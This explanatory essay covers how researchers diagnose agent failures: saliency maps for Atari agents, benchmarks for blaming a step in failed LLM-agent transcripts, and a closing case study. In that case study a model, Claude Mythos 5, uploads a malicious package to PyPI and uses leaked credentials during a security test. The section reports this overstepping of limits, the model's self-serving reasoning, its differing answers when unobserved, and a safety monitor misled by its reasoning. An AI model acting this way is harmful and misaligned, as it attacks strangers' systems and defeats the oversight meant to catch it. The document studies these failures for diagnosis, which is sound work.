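In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind the wall and score quickly. The saliency maps were bright at a partly finished tunnel, which suggested that the agent recognised tunnels and aimed at them. But the network might have been sensitive to that part of the screen for some other reason. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the gap. Instead, the gap became dimmer on the map when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right.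 The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks, but the original pattern still didn't reappear.

Brightness therefore depended heavily on location. The researchers conclude that the popular story does not hold for all possible tunnels, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them. They also measured only how the map changed. Finding out whether the agent aims would require counting how often it sends the ball towards a gap in a new position.

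In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward. Or, since the game is deterministic, it might have memorised which action to take at each score and used the display as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
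- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The edits harmed play to different degrees, usually because the agent died early. Yet the brightness of the score stayed close to its original pattern. In the object maps, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one were insignificant, but according to the p-values in their appendix, only the correlation of 0.041 was insignificant. All four are weak either way. Some of the correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers set brightness to zero after the agent died.

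The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score made the agent play worse. But the map couldn't show what the agent used the score for, and the edits didn't fully settle this either. An agent that used the score to keep its place on a memorised route would play worse after the edits, but unfamiliar numbers might also disrupt an agent that used the score in some other way. A more specific test would display the score from a later point on the usual route and check whether the agent makes the moves that belong there.

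The third claim concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed to the researchers themselves to become brighter as they approached the player. The obvious explanation was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. It might instead respond to enemies at any distance, or stay safe by following a memorised route. Across 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent link between brightness and distance. One of the five enemies was clearly brighter when near, another was brighter when far away, and the other three showed no significant trend. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations with distance ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant.

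The perturbation maps fit the viewers' impression a little better. In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly brighter when near, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.191 to −0.320. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still had a significant correlation, and it was weaker (−0.126). Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as the part of the board where enemies tend to come close, could explain the difference. This experiment also measured brightness rather than the agent's moves, so it did not settle whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

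### From the agent to the episode

All three experiments test general claims about an agent, so they can't settle what happened in a particular game. Suppose the Amidar agent runs into an enemy that was bright on the saliency map in the last few frames, and an investigator says that the agent saw the enemy but misjudged the distance. The experiments give good reason not to infer this from the map, but they don't rule out that distance mattered here. The investigator could restore the game to just before the collision, move only the enemy, and see whether the agent turns away.

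*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test of a single decision. A Pac-Man agent did not take the shortest path to a pill. It might have been avoiding a ghost or failed to recognise the path. The program generates an altered screen, as close as possible to the original, that should make the agent choose a different action. The altered screen had no ghost, and the agent took the shortest path, which suggests that it had taken the detour to avoid the ghost.

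Each generated screen needs checking, because the three Pac-Man agents took the intended action on only 46% to 59% of the screens made for them. The program may also change more than the viewer notices, and some people in the study complained of visual artefacts.

### Whether the maps help people find faults

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from an early test by Greydanus and colleagues. They added pixels to the top of the Breakout screen that gave away an expert player's most likely move, and trained one agent that could rely on this hint. A second agent trained with random hints, so it had to use the game itself. The two played almost identically. The researchers asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy:

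| Students saw | Agent using the hint | Agent using the game | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Videos with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The improvement is large, but everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of it may come from watching a second time. The fault also suited the method, because it involved a separate patch of the screen that no good strategy would need.

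Maps helped less with ordinary play. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Pac-Man's next move from either screenshots or object maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. Results varied widely between scenes. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted it would go down. Maps may be most useful when an agent's priorities differ from a human player's.

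Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with bars that showed how much reward of each type the agent expected from an action. They divided 124 people without AI training into four groups, who saw the maps, the bars, both or neither, and asked each person to describe how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both did significantly better than the group with neither. Across all the groups, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and the maps had a marginal one (p = 0.086).

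This agent also had a fault that the researchers had not planted. It predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. A map can show that a friendly fort affects the agent's estimate, but it doesn't show that the agent predicts a penalty it will never receive. For three of the 14 decisions, however, people who saw both displays made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best.

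In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to summaries of an agent's most important moments. According to *GANterfactual-RL*, the maps gave no benefit beyond the summaries, and people scored 37% of the maximum when asked about the agents' strategies. In a similar task in *GANterfactual-RL*, people who saw the generated screens scored an average of 1.65 out of 3, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the originals. The first group was no better at choosing the right agent for a given goal, and no more satisfied with the explanations.

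People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helped them. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), over 89% of 63 participants said a new kind of saliency map helped them understand an agent, but that question doesn't test whether they understood the agent correctly.

Other studies set people a task closer to diagnosis. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked non-experts to use altered screens to work out which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. One agent couldn't see the player's own gun. Huber, Demmler and colleagues report that the screens helped people identify the flawed agent, and suggest that the clue was an object that never changed while others did.

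In a debugging study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people had to work out what triggered an agent's fault. Those who could search for situations of their choice and watch what the agent did in them did better than those who watched a prepared summary. Six people in the search group revised their first hypothesis, and four of the six improved their answer. The numbers are small and the study did not test saliency maps, but it suggests that people diagnose faults better when they can check their own guesses.

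### When the maps disagree

An investigator who makes several maps of the same frame may get different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had met this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the median rank correlation between methods in that comparison below 0.5, although people widely treat the methods as interchangeable.

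The same paper argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to measure the same quantity. Methods for explaining game-playing agents often are not, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* when they compared five methods on four games. An agent's Q-value combines how good the current situation is with how good a particular action is. SARFA, introduced in *Explain Your Move* (2019) to pick out what is specific to the chosen action, best identified the pixels relevant to that action. All the other methods regularly marked the game's score, which shows how well the game is going but not which action to take. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked it.

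When a saliency map highlights the score, it may therefore show only that the score affects the agent's expectations. In Amidar, changing the score also changed how well the agent played, which the map alone could not have established.

Greydanus and colleagues' method had a different problem in this comparison. Its maps changed relatively little when the researchers randomised the network's last layer, which most directly affects the choice of action. The formula adds up changes over all actions, including those the agent didn't choose. Measuring changes for only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on what that layer had learned.

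Results also depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. The researchers covered the whole screen, uncovered the pixels that were brightest on the saliency map first, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. Maps made by covering regions in black did well if the test also used black. When the test used random noise, randomly generated maps beat all five methods in two of the four games at finding what mattered to the agent's action. Making the maps with a perturbation suited to the noise improved their results, but they then did about as badly as random maps in the black test.

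*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise examines how the choice of baseline, the value that stands for a missing input, leads to misinterpretation. A claim that a patch mattered is incomplete without an alternative to that patch, as with the false instruction in the refund case. Before choosing a method, an investigator should decide what the alternative is and whether the question is about the agent's move or its expectations, because picking the most convincing map afterwards makes it easy to find support for a story.

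### Using maps to choose experiments

Recent work tries to make saliency maps more reliable by measuring them and testing what they suggest. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the map's brightness over each object's pixels, average the totals over a fixed set of screens, and track the averages through training. They then compare agents trained in different ways, check behaviour directly, and repeat the main analyses with other kinds of map.

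In Breakout, the saliency maps for agents trained with two of the four algorithms had about 60% of their total brightness on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other agents. If those figures reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks' colour should harm the first group more. The change made the first group's performance collapse and left the second group almost unaffected. Changing the score display and the wall harmed neither group. The experiment tested an interpretation with a prediction that could have failed, as did the weight edits that blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws.

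In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the maps showed that agents still responded to that ball. When an agent could reach either ball but not both, it sometimes went for the unrewarded one. This is a plausible way to discover an unwanted habit produced by training before it causes an obvious failure.

The method requires someone to list the objects in advance, and relations such as distance are hard to label, so it would be hard to apply to the claim about Amidar's enemies. The averages describe an agent's habits over many screens, so they don't show why it acted as it did in one game.

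Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, and the three tested claims in their survey support this use. Maps of two agents led researchers to suspect memorisation. In tests, one agent ignored an extra pellet placed beside its usual route in Ms. Pac-Man, and the other kept shooting from the left in Space Invaders after the researchers inverted the enemy formation. In Seaquest, researchers suspected that an agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen, and further runs showed that suffocation was its main cause of death. Three successes are weak evidence of how often such guesses are right, since researchers may be less likely to publish guesses that turn out to be wrong.

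A saliency map can also direct attention to a cause outside the episode. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents did not seem to track the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. The agents might have been unable to recognise ghosts, or training might have given them too little reason to avoid ghosts. Retraining with a penalty would help decide between these explanations, because agents that can recognise ghosts should then learn to avoid them.

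## Human labels and automatic verdicts on failed transcripts

People usually diagnose a language-model agent's failure by reading the transcript and naming the step that went wrong. A developer with thousands of failed runs would rather have a language model read them. Researchers test such models by comparing their verdicts with human labels, so the test is limited by the quality of those labels.

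### How people labelled Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that many later studies use. It contains 184 failed transcripts from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together to answer a question. Of these transcripts, 126 come from teams assembled by a program and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps.

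Three experts divided the transcripts among themselves. For each transcript, one expert named the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and noted any doubts. The work took about 84 hours, partly because checking a web search meant visiting the pages the agent had visited. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, and then each checked another's work.

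This procedure makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show how often two experts working alone would choose the same step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists marked the first false step in language models' written reasoning. Pairs of physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if adjacent steps counted as a match. The people who labelled failed coding runs for *TrajAudit* (2026) did better, with agreement on the step of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

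### Definitions of the decisive step

People may also name different steps because they are looking for different things. The simplest instruction is to find the earliest error. The physicists did this, marking the first false claim even if another step was more responsible for the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues add a but-for test that applies only to mistakes. They call a step decisive if it contains a mistake and the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, with all earlier steps unchanged. If several steps qualify, they label the earliest.

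The definition is somewhat unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make a harmless slip at step 3 decisive even if the real mistake came at step 16, because the adjustment would also correct step 16. The definition makes more sense if the agents continue on their own after the correction, but then the result can depend on chance.

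A single step may also not be enough to explain a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that 81% of the 143 transcripts in another collection, TRAIL, have more than one marked error, with an average of four per transcript. If two errors were each enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not prevent it, so neither would be decisive. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, therefore look for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the right answer. Halpern's 2015 definition can similarly name a joint cause.

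In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drop the rescue condition and label every step that was wrong given what came before it, was not corrected later and contributed to the failure. They argue that errors often compound, and that labellers cannot check whether replacing a step would have prevented the failure, because they have neither a perfect replacement action nor a way to rerun the transcript.

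### A miscounted list of films

In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) work through a Who&When transcript in which the agents had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12, the agent WebSurfer retrieves a table, and at step 16 the agent Assistant uses it to compare the rankings. The count reported at step 19 is five, but the correct count is six. The table lists *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* eleventh, but Assistant includes *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*.

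The human label names step 16, and so does Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA. The definitions mostly lead to the same answer, but the plain but-for test does not:

| Test | Step 12: retrieve table | Step 16: compare rankings | Step 19: report count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error | not an error | chosen | too late |
| Earliest error whose correction rescues the run | not an error | chosen | too late |
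| Smallest set whose correction rescues the run | not needed | enough alone | enough alone, if it counts as a decision |
| All uncorrected errors that contributed | not an error | included | arguable |
| But-for test | depends on the alternative | passes | passes |

Step 19 passes the but-for test because reporting six there would have given the right answer. Rafi and colleagues exclude steps that only pass on earlier information, so step 19 qualifies for their set only if it did some counting of its own. For Yeh and colleagues, whether it qualifies depends on whether faithfully repeating a wrong result counts as an error.

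Step 12 shows why the definitions need the word "error". If WebSurfer had returned a table that stopped at tenth place, Assistant could hardly have included the eleventh film. Compared with that alternative, retrieving the longer table was a but-for cause of the wrong count, but it was not a mistake. Under the rule in *SearchAuditor* (2026), if the trouble first appears in a tool's output, labellers blame the step that made the call if the call was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misused the output. By this rule, too, they would blame step 16.

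The label still doesn't explain why Assistant made the mistake. Assistant may have misread the table, relied on what it remembered about the films, or made an unlucky random choice. Rerunning step 16 many times would show whether the error was a fluke. If it wasn't, swapping the two films in the table would help distinguish the other two explanations, because an agent relying on memory should give the same list.

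### Scores from 2025 to autumn 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for naming the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. These figures average the results for both parts of the benchmark, with and without access to the correct answer. Random guessing would find the step in 19.1% of the short transcripts and 4.2% of the hand-built team's longer ones.

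Scores have since risen considerably. FALAT's results date from June 2026. The newest figures come from DeFA, SOAP and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also tested recent commercial models by prompting them directly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOAP.

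| Method | Program-assembled teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| FALAT (June 2026) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP (October 2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best recent model, asked directly (October 2026) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

On both parts combined, DeFA identified the labelled step in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases, depending on the underlying model. The same models identified it in only 14.7% to 17.9% of cases when given the whole transcript at once.

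Small differences between these scores mean little. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of the transcripts, including 29 from the hand-built team, so a single transcript changes that team's score by more than three percentage points. The studies also used different underlying models. Without any special method, three of the five commercial models matched or beat FALAT, which used weaker models, on both parts, so much of the progress since 2025 may come from better models.

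### Search, replay and learning from successes

FALAT and DeFA search for dependencies between steps. FALAT first uses the task description, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer to work out how the task should go. It does this without looking at the intermediate steps, to keep the agents' mistaken reasoning from influencing it. It then marks suspicious steps and classifies the links between them by whether the later step builds on the earlier one, corrects it, introduces a new error or is unrelated. It discards steps whose effects never reached the answer, keeps up to three candidates, and checks whether fixing each would recover the right answer. DeFA traces where each suspicious step got its information and which later steps used it. A language model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

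Both methods predict the rescue from the transcript, whereas replay methods rerun the agent. REFLECT adds a repair message to the recorded conversation at the suspected step and lets the agent continue, with placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step as controls. AgenTracer uses counterfactual reruns and planted errors to label transcripts, then trains a smaller model on those labels. Once trained, that model only reads transcripts, so its verdict on a new failure is also a prediction.

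Yeh and colleagues' method, OAT, learns from successful runs alone. It represents each step by a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and learns from about 100 successful runs how these numbers usually develop. In a failed run, the score of step t is

e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²

where h_t is the actual representation and ĥ_t is the one OAT would expect in a successful run. The steps that deviate most become the suspects. On runs similar to its training data, OAT's suspects matched the labelled steps with an F1 score of 0.435, where 1 would mean no missed or extra steps. GPT-5 scored 0.181, but two standard methods for detecting outliers scored 0.411, so most of the advantage came from learning what successful steps look like rather than from OAT's more elaborate model. A high score also means only that a step was unusual. An agent might recover from an unusual step and then fail at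 a very ordinary-looking one.

The most unusual step is often a consequence of the error. In an example from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover. Those attempts can look worse than the click. SOAP therefore passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that the language model attended to while processing it. SOAP learns from unlabelled failed runs, although the researchers used labelled transcripts to choose its settings.

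### High scores from surface clues

A method can also match the labels without diagnosing the failure. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, creates failures by planting one error in a run, so the faulty step is known in advance. DeFA found the right step in 76% to 80% of a sample of these transcripts, far more often than in the original benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that planted errors can leave clues that make the faulty step easier to find.

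In 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Two small models trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, without that training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of models without such training fell by at most 9.

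Natural failures don't contain the same clues. On another benchmark with both kinds of failure, a simple classifier that saw only the text of one step at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors also came from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

*VERSE* (2026) used human labels on 208 failed coding runs and found that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. On Who&When Pro, the step was identified more reliably than the kind of error, which DeFA classified correctly in only 34% to 41% of cases. Clues left by planting errors could help explain this difference, since they would make the step easier to find without revealing the kind of error, but the two studies also used different categories.

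### What models register and what they answer

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step still encode the right one in their activations. They studied seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of every step in a transcript and trained a probe to recognise the labelled step. On new transcripts, they took the step with the highest probe score as the prediction.

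The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short transcripts and 28.6% of the long ones, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The researchers then tried to close the gap with an intervention called grafting. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text it draws on, tended to focus on the labelled step. The researchers used a vote across these heads to select a step, then pushed other heads, which influence the answer, towards that step's number. Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2% on the short transcripts and 10.7% on the long ones.

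"Knows" overstates this result. The probe learned from labelled examples, and labels also determined which heads could vote, while the prompted model had no such help. The probe may have learned the sort of clue that Xu and Gao found. Even the smallest model's probe scored 36.5% on the short transcripts, well above GPT-4o's result in 2025, so a classifier trained on the same labels using only wording and position would be a useful comparison. Grafting shows that feeding in the heads' vote can improve the answer, but not that the model had already diagnosed the failure and not reported it.

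### When a judge disagrees with the label

If a judge and a label identify different steps, either may be wrong, or they may have been produced to answer different questions. Naagarajan and Streif found a clear case of the last possibility in τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers and a database records the result. They call a step decisive if it changed the database in a way that made the correct final state unreachable. They replayed 596 failed runs and found a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the other runs, the agent had stopped too early, and the label was assigned by convention to the point where the agent gave up.

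A rule that always chose the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets where this kind of failure dominated. A language model that read the transcripts did worse because it tended to pick an earlier root cause. Much of its apparent error came from using a different definition of "decisive". When the researchers instructed it to count giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

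The refund case could produce the same disagreement. The decisive step by Naagarajan and Streif's definition is issuing the refund, because until then a warehouse check could still have prevented it. A reader looking for the first error would instead choose the step where the agent accepted the customer's false rule.

### Testing labels by rerunning the agent

To find out whether a label itself is wrong, someone has to rerun the agent. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs. They restored the state after a given step and let the same agent continue many times. If V_t is the share of continuations from step t that succeed, the loss at that step is

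Δ_t = V_(t−1) − V_t

Four language models had each named the first mistake in these runs. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the 162 steps they named, and only 7 of the steps coincided with the largest fall. A person with a software background also labeled 30 of the runs and found no mistake in 7 of them. The researchers tested 10 of the person's 23 labels and found no fall at 5 of those steps. Only 2 of the 23 coincided with the largest fall.

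The agent's success rate often fell most at an inconspicuous step. In one run, it dropped from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Judges tended to choose a later step, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis or acted on it.

These results don't show that two-thirds of the labels were wrong. The judges were asked to find the first mistake, which may not be the most harmful one. With only 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, a small fall is also easy to miss. As with redrawing a decision, a mistake the agent makes almost every time shows little effect. Correcting it might still rescue the run, which is all Who&When's definition requires.

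Shen and colleagues' own measure is uncertain too. In simulations based on their results, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss, so any label naming one step would have left out more than half of that loss.

A direct test of a Who&When-style label requires replacing the labelled step with a corrected one. The *TrajAudit* labellers did this for a random sample of 30 of their labels, without consulting the reference solution and keeping everything before the step unchanged. They take the result as evidence that the labelled steps lie on a causal path to the failure, but not as proof that each was the only cause.

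Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis without labels, by whether its correction works better than a placebo. They argue that scoring against labels counts a different but equally effective repair as wrong. On their 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. Forcing a strong model to make its correction at the last step lowered its result by 17 points, so choosing the last step, which works well on τ-bench labels, didn't help here. For 5 of the failures, no model could make a repair with one action.

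Such tests are rare. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. Depending on the classifier, only one or three of the papers restored a state from the middle of a run and let the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should provide this kind of evidence, or use a method that others have checked against it.

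They also show how a rerun can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored exact copies. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low rate of tool failure and in 20 at a higher rate, because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault, so an investigator should first replay the failed run without any correction and check that it matches the original.

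## Mistaken belief or biased reasoning: Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

In 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the real internet while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic explained the episode twice within six weeks and reached different conclusions. For the second explanation, the company edited what the model had observed, replayed parts of the run, questioned the model and examined its activations.

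The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look, but a configuration error had left internet access open. The model reached the internet around action 30 of nearly 1,900. By action 69, it had decided to reach its fictional target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account and eventually succeeded.

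Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that scan new software. One of the computers leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

At least four explanations fit this transcript. The model may have made an honest mistake, since its instructions ruled out internet access and practice networks often imitate real systems. It may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It may not have cared whether its targets were real. Or it may have kept going mainly because it had already started. They make different predictions:

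| Explanation | Same evidence, shown without the run's history | Stronger signs that the target is real | Certainty that the target is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | still looks simulated | the model becomes more cautious | it stops |
| Biased reading | looks real | it explains them away | it stops |
| Indifference | no clear prediction | it continues | it continues |
| Momentum | looks real | any caution soon fades | it stops, but may start again |

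Some of these explanations are compatible. For example, momentum might have biased the model's reading. But the mistake wasn't honest if the reading was biased, and a model that reliably stops once it knows the truth is not indifferent to the truth.

### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, a week after the company began reviewing its transcripts. It covered Mythos 5, the older Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model, which had all broken into real systems during exercises from the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model and its tools. Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they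 found were simulated.

The July post already contained evidence of biased reasoning. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. CyberScoop reported that the model had talked itself out of the right conclusion. When security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors. Anthropic wrote that the model's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, but still accepted its belief in a simulation as the main explanation.

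On August 31, 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as faults in the models, alongside the operational fault. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Some of the press continued to repeat the earlier explanation. The Next Web's report on the September assessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still said that the environment had accidentally misled the model "and the model believed it".

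One of Anthropic's automatic monitors was misled in much the same way. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic concludes that the reasoning had led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless.

The operational failure is still part of the explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, which makes the open connection a but-for cause of the upload. This is compatible with biased reasoning, because a model can also reason badly in a misconfigured environment. The dispute is over whether the model's belief was honest.

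### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

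The model could therefore recognise the evidence. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a question that the model in the run was free to ignore. They also hadn't seen the prompt, and its statement that there was no internet access should change how anyone who trusts it interprets an ambiguous output. A fairer comparison would show the copies the original prompt with each output, but none of the model's earlier actions. It would also help to know how often the copies mistake simulated outputs for real ones.

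Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure stayed around 60% until action 170 and dropped to about 15% by action 250. It was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1400. The prompt hadn't changed, and signs that the systems were real had been accumulating, so trust in the prompt can't explain the fall.

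The model's answers also seem to have depended on how the history of the run was presented. In long runs, software occasionally replaces the earlier history with a summary, a step called compaction. Acknowledgement fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second, though these changes don't show which details of the presentation made the difference.

Anthropic takes the early peak of 88% as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. The answers don't quite establish that, because the question may have made the model consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored. The model's unprompted remark about a real attack is better evidence that this possibility had occurred to it.

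Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators would not see (27% of the time) than when it was asked normally (13%). It may have been holding back when it expected people to read its answers. But a secret question could also have made the exercise seem less artificial, so the difference may not be due to the audience alone. Anthropic also found that the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time just after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

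When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model backtracked and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. An honest agent can change its mind on reflection, but here the model had received no new evidence, only a reminder that its estimate was inconsistent with its plan.

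Even an estimate of 2% would not have excused the upload. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, blame depends on how likely the actor should have thought the harm was, and the tool outputs supported a much higher probability.

### Two edits that gave opposite answers

If the model's belief was driving its actions, changing the belief should have changed the actions. Anthropic tested this by editing the output just before two points in the run and letting the model continue for five turns. The first point was action 58, when the model was exploring and had done nothing harmful, and the second was action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, and others added signs of a simulation.

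At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with added signs of reality, up from about 11% without them. But it acted outside the practice network in about 45% of replays with or without them. At action 58, it did so in about 74% to 89% of replays across versions, and the edits had no significant effect. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and went ahead.

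Anthropic then added a line to the edited output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading this, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The certificate edit alone suggests that the model's actions didn't depend on whether it believed its targets were real, while the explicit statement suggests that they did. Both results make sense if the model would stop only when it was nearly certain. Suppose it continues as long as it puts the chance of a real target below 90%. Evidence that raises its estimate from 5% to 50% will change what it writes but won't stop it, while a statement that raises the estimate to 99% will. A careful agent would stop at a much lower probability, because even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is serious. If this account is right,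 the model's belief did affect its actions, but it was reckless because it required too much certainty before stopping.

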